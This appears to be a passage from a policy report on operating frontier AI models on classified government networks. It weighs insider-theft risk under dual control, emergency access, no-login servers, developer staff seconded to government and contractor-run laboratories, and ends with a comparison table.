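If a power cut restarts the servers overnight, the developer's staff don't need to respond, provided the key-release service is inside the air gap. The servers show that they are running approved software, and the service releases the key under a policy the developer set months earlier.

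Recovery is harder if the restart fails because a security certificate built into the serving software has expired. The host's technician can replace the certificate, but the repaired software no longer matches the version in the developer's policy, so the machines can't get the key. The developer's on-call engineer might be an hour away. If the engineer isn't cleared for the operation, the technician can't explain why the repair is urgent.

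Each employer could keep someone on site all night, but each round-the-clock post takes five or more people, so the two employers would need at least ten to cover an event that may happen twice a year. Sites more often provide emergency access, sometimes called "break-glass" access, which lets one person act without the second approval for a limited time. Using it sets off an alert and leads to a review in the morning.

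Here the technician would use the emergency permission to approve the repaired software. But someone who can approve any software can also approve a version that copies the weights. The permission should therefore be as narrow as the two employers can make it, for example by allowing a new certificate and no other change. The person using it must also be unable to edit the record. The Defense Department's *Cloud Security Playbook Overview* calls for logs that malicious actors can't alter "even when they act as system administrators".

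The host may have a safer choice, which is to leave the model down until morning and send urgent work to another supplier's model.

### Why the risk is higher than one in a thousand

In the earlier invented example, each host administrator had a 0.05 per cent chance of an incident in a year, and each developer engineer had a 0.1 per cent chance. Over three years that came to 5.8 per cent for the 40 administrators and 1.8 per cent for the six engineers. If theft now requires a dishonest person on each side, and dishonesty on one side has no connection with dishonesty on the other, the chance that both sides fail is

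0.058 × 0.018 ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1 per cent. That would be more than 50 times better than relying on the host's administrators alone. Under these assumptions the true risk would be lower still, because the two thieves would also have to find each other.

Collusion is the most obvious reason to distrust that figure. A foreign intelligence service that had recruited one of the engineers would know whose help it needed next and could try to recruit them too. If this raised the chance of finding a willing administrator from 5.8 to 30 per cent, the combined risk would be about 0.5 per cent, five times the original estimate.

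People with different employers can also come to share a loyalty. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) describes Microsoft's investigation into the Israeli military's use of the company's cloud. According to the Guardian, the investigators examined whether Microsoft's Israeli employees felt torn between the company and the military. The Decoder reports no finding on that point. A developer's engineer who used to serve in the host's armed forces, as many people with clearances did, might feel torn between the developer and the host.

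Emergency access can add a lot of risk even though it is rarely used. Suppose four of the 40 administrators can use it to act alone. The chance that at least one of them does so dishonestly within three years is 1 − 0.9995^12, or 0.6 per cent. Adding the risk from everyone else brings the total to about 0.7 per cent, seven times the figure without emergency access. A thief among the four doesn't have to wait for a fault such as a power cut, because an administrator can usually cause one.

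Rubber-stamping could do the most damage. Suppose each side approves half of the other's dishonest requests without checking them properly, and a thief gets one attempt. Half of 1.8 per cent plus half of 5.8 per cent is 3.8 per cent, so most of the benefit is lost.

Half may not be too pessimistic, because busy offices do approve things carelessly. The defence department's inspector general audited Advana, a data platform that draws on 437 of the department's systems. According to MeriTalk's *DOD IG Flags Advana Interface Control Weaknesses, Raising Data Accuracy Issues*, the office in charge had given 26 of 29 privileged users access without accurate and complete request forms. Officials cited high turnover and staff shortages, among other reasons. The audit doesn't suggest that any of the 26 was dishonest, but a dishonest applicant would probably have been given access too.

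The best remedy is probably to ask for fewer approvals. An official can read three requests a week but will stop reading them at 60 a day. The two employers could reserve dual control for exporting weights, replacing filters, and changing the software that handles either, and leave restarts and disk repairs to one person. Planting bad requests would test both the approvers and the escorts.

None of this helps against somebody who wants to stop the service, because either side can withhold a signature. The relevant risk is the chance that at least one side has a dishonest member, 7.5 per cent in the example. Honest people can cause the same deadlock. In a dispute like the one over Claude, a developer with the keys could decline to renew them, which Anthropic had no means of doing. The customer can protect itself by insisting that keys for an approved version never expire, but the developer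 could not then withdraw a model it had come to consider dangerous.

### Machines that nobody can log in to

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has tried to remove its own staff's access with Nitro, the hardware and software underneath its cloud servers. According to Amazon, nobody can log in to a Nitro server as an administrator or read a customer's memory, and its staff can only send a limited set of commands, which the system authenticates and logs. Some accelerators protect a model in a similar way. They encrypt data travelling to and from the main processor, and either encrypt their own memory or block outside programs from reading it. An operator could then keep the model running without seeing the weights or the prompts. But somebody still has to write and update the protective software, and whoever can sign a new version could add a login or a command that copies memory. The host therefore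 has to trust a few engineers at the cloud and chip companies instead of 40 administrators.

Dual control over those signatures would reduce that risk. The customer also has to restrict its own administrators, because Nitro is designed to keep Amazon's staff out of a customer's virtual machine, not the people the customer lets in. Faults also take longer to find if nobody can look inside a running system, because the engineers would have to reproduce them on a test machine with harmless data, much as Anthropic must when it can't see a classified prompt.

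### Developer staff who enter government service

A developer's engineer who becomes a government employee can take orders directly from officials and face government discipline. Two new US programmes bring technology company staff into government, but neither is known to have put a member in charge of a frontier model on a classified network.

Detachment 201 is an Army Reserve unit for technology executives. The Army commissioned its first four members as lieutenant colonels in June 2025: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief. It commissioned three more a year later. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) describes them as part-time strategic advisers who keep their civilian careers and have worked on subjects such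 as munitions supply and counter-drone technology. They must serve at least 112 hours a year, or 14 eight-hour days, which is not enough time to run a model.

The unit is still a useful test of the conflict-of-interest rules. At its launch, the Army said it would try to avoid conflicts between the officers' duties and the companies they still worked for, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. By June 2026, a spokesman was saying that members must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* adds that members must disclose their finances and that lawyers review each assignment. The Democracy Defenders Fund, a watchdog group, has nevertheless asked the department's inspector general to investigate the appointments. People may disagree about whether an adviser should recuse himself from recommending that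 the Army buy more AI, which could help his own company even if he names no supplier.

The US Tech Force is closer to a staffing plan. According to MeriTalk, the federal Office of Personnel Management launched it in December 2025 with about 25 partner companies to recruit roughly 1,000 technologists for terms of up to two years. The partners include OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Palantir. Most recruits will be early in their careers, but Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reports that the programme also aims to recruit more than 100 managers from the partner companies.

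Those managers can remain employees of their companies on unpaid leave and keep their restricted stock units, which are promised shares that the company hands over in instalments while the person stays employed. A federal law forbids outside pay for government work, but the Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) concluded that such shares don't violate it on their face, because the employee earned them before joining the government. An engineer with $600,000 of shares due over three years would receive $200,000 a year from the old employer, probably more than the government would pay.

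The Justice Department's opinion rests on the assumption, made at OPM's request, that members will stay out of "any matter affecting their origin company". It also assumes a large, publicly traded company with many kinds of customers, and does not address shares in start-ups. It suggests that a company with an unusually strong relationship with an agency might choose not to send staff there, although the law doesn't require this.

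If OpenAI sent an engineer to the defence department on these terms, she would be most valuable running or testing OpenAI's models. But recommending that the department accept a new version, or reporting that the old one was unreliable, would clearly affect her company. The underlying law is somewhat narrower than OPM's assumption. The Office of Government Ethics explains that it bars an employee from participating "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would have a direct and predictable effect on certain financial interests. The CDC's *Financial Conflicts of Interests and Impartiality* includes the interests of an organisation that employs her among these. She could probably restart a server but probably couldn't approve an update, and a government lawyer might have to review her tasks one at a time.

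Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that his office would not have accepted someone who advised on AI while holding AI stock. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, has offered the safeguard of keeping people from the private sector out of procurement decisions (Fortune (2026)). But the engineer who decides whether a model passes its tests greatly influences the purchase without signing anything.

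The engineer could work on another developer's model instead. That avoids the most direct conflict, but it might give an OpenAI employee access to Google's weights. Google would have good reason to object, since she could return to OpenAI within two years. *OPM IG Complaint re Scott Kupor financial conflict of interest* (2026), from the watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), points out that the companies can nominate candidates, who may later go back to them.

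An engineer who resigns, sells her shares and joins the civil service has a much smaller conflict of interest. But she gives up a great deal of money, and her knowledge of the developer's newest models starts to go out of date the day she leaves.

### Contractor-operated laboratories

The national laboratories use an older arrangement to keep scarce experts working with government secrets. The government owns the site and equipment, while a contractor employs the staff and runs the laboratory. The University of California operated Los Alamos from 1943 until 2006, and Triad, the third operator, took over in 2018. Most employees kept their jobs at each change, so the government could replace the management without losing the people who understood the machines. An agency that dismissed an AI developer could not count on keeping the developer's engineers.

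The government also has strong financial leverage over such a contractor. In 2014 a drum of radioactive waste packed at Los Alamos burst in an underground repository and closed it for almost three years. The Energy Department cut the Los Alamos operator's fee for that year by about 90 per cent and later put the contract out to bid. That leverage didn't prevent the accident, but the penalty was clearer than any known to apply to an AI developer whose filter fails.

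Federal rules for research centres of this type also suit a site that runs several developers' models. The centres may receive sensitive data from the government and its suppliers that an ordinary contractor would not see. In return, they must avoid conflicts of interest and are not supposed to use that access to compete with private companies. A laboratory contractor could therefore hold weights from both OpenAI and Google with less conflict of interest than an engineer on leave from either company.

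This arrangement still has the weaknesses of operation by host staff, and a team that ran four companies' models would be a very attractive target for a spy. The laboratories also took decades to build their expertise, whereas an agency that wants a frontier model this year may have to hire most of its specialists from the developers.

The table compares these arrangements with the two simpler ones, in which either the developer's engineers or the host's staff run the model. Its entries are judgements about a typical deployment, and a particular contract could change them.

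| Arrangement | Insider exposure | Accountability | Customer sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's cleared engineers operate the model | More people can read prompts, unless host staff lose access | Only the developer can dismiss them; the host can bar them | Weak, because the developer can recall its staff |
| Host or integrator staff operate it | Developer's staff see no prompts, but host administrators may reach the weights | Host or integrator disciplines its own staff; developer may never see the logs | Strong day to day, though the developer still trains each new model |
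| Cleared escorts supervise outside engineers | Escorts can block direct access, but may miss a harmful command | Logs can name both people, who may blame each other | Host still relies on the outside engineers' knowledge |
| Developer and host share dual control | Low for weights and filters if approvals are careful; little change for prompts | Signatures show who approved each change | Either side can block a change, so the host needs versions approved in advance |
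| Nobody can log in to the machines | Few people can reach the weights or prompts, mainly those who sign the software | Logs record every command, but faults are hard to investigate | Host depends on the cloud and chip companies for updates |
| Developer's staff join the government | Similar to host staff, but they may take what they learn back to a developer | Government can direct and discipline them; shares and a job to return to divide their loyalty | Fairly strong until their terms end |
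| A laboratory contractor operates it | Similar to host staff, with several developers' weights perhaps in one place | Government can cut the fee or replace the contractor | Strong, because most staff can stay when the contractor changes |
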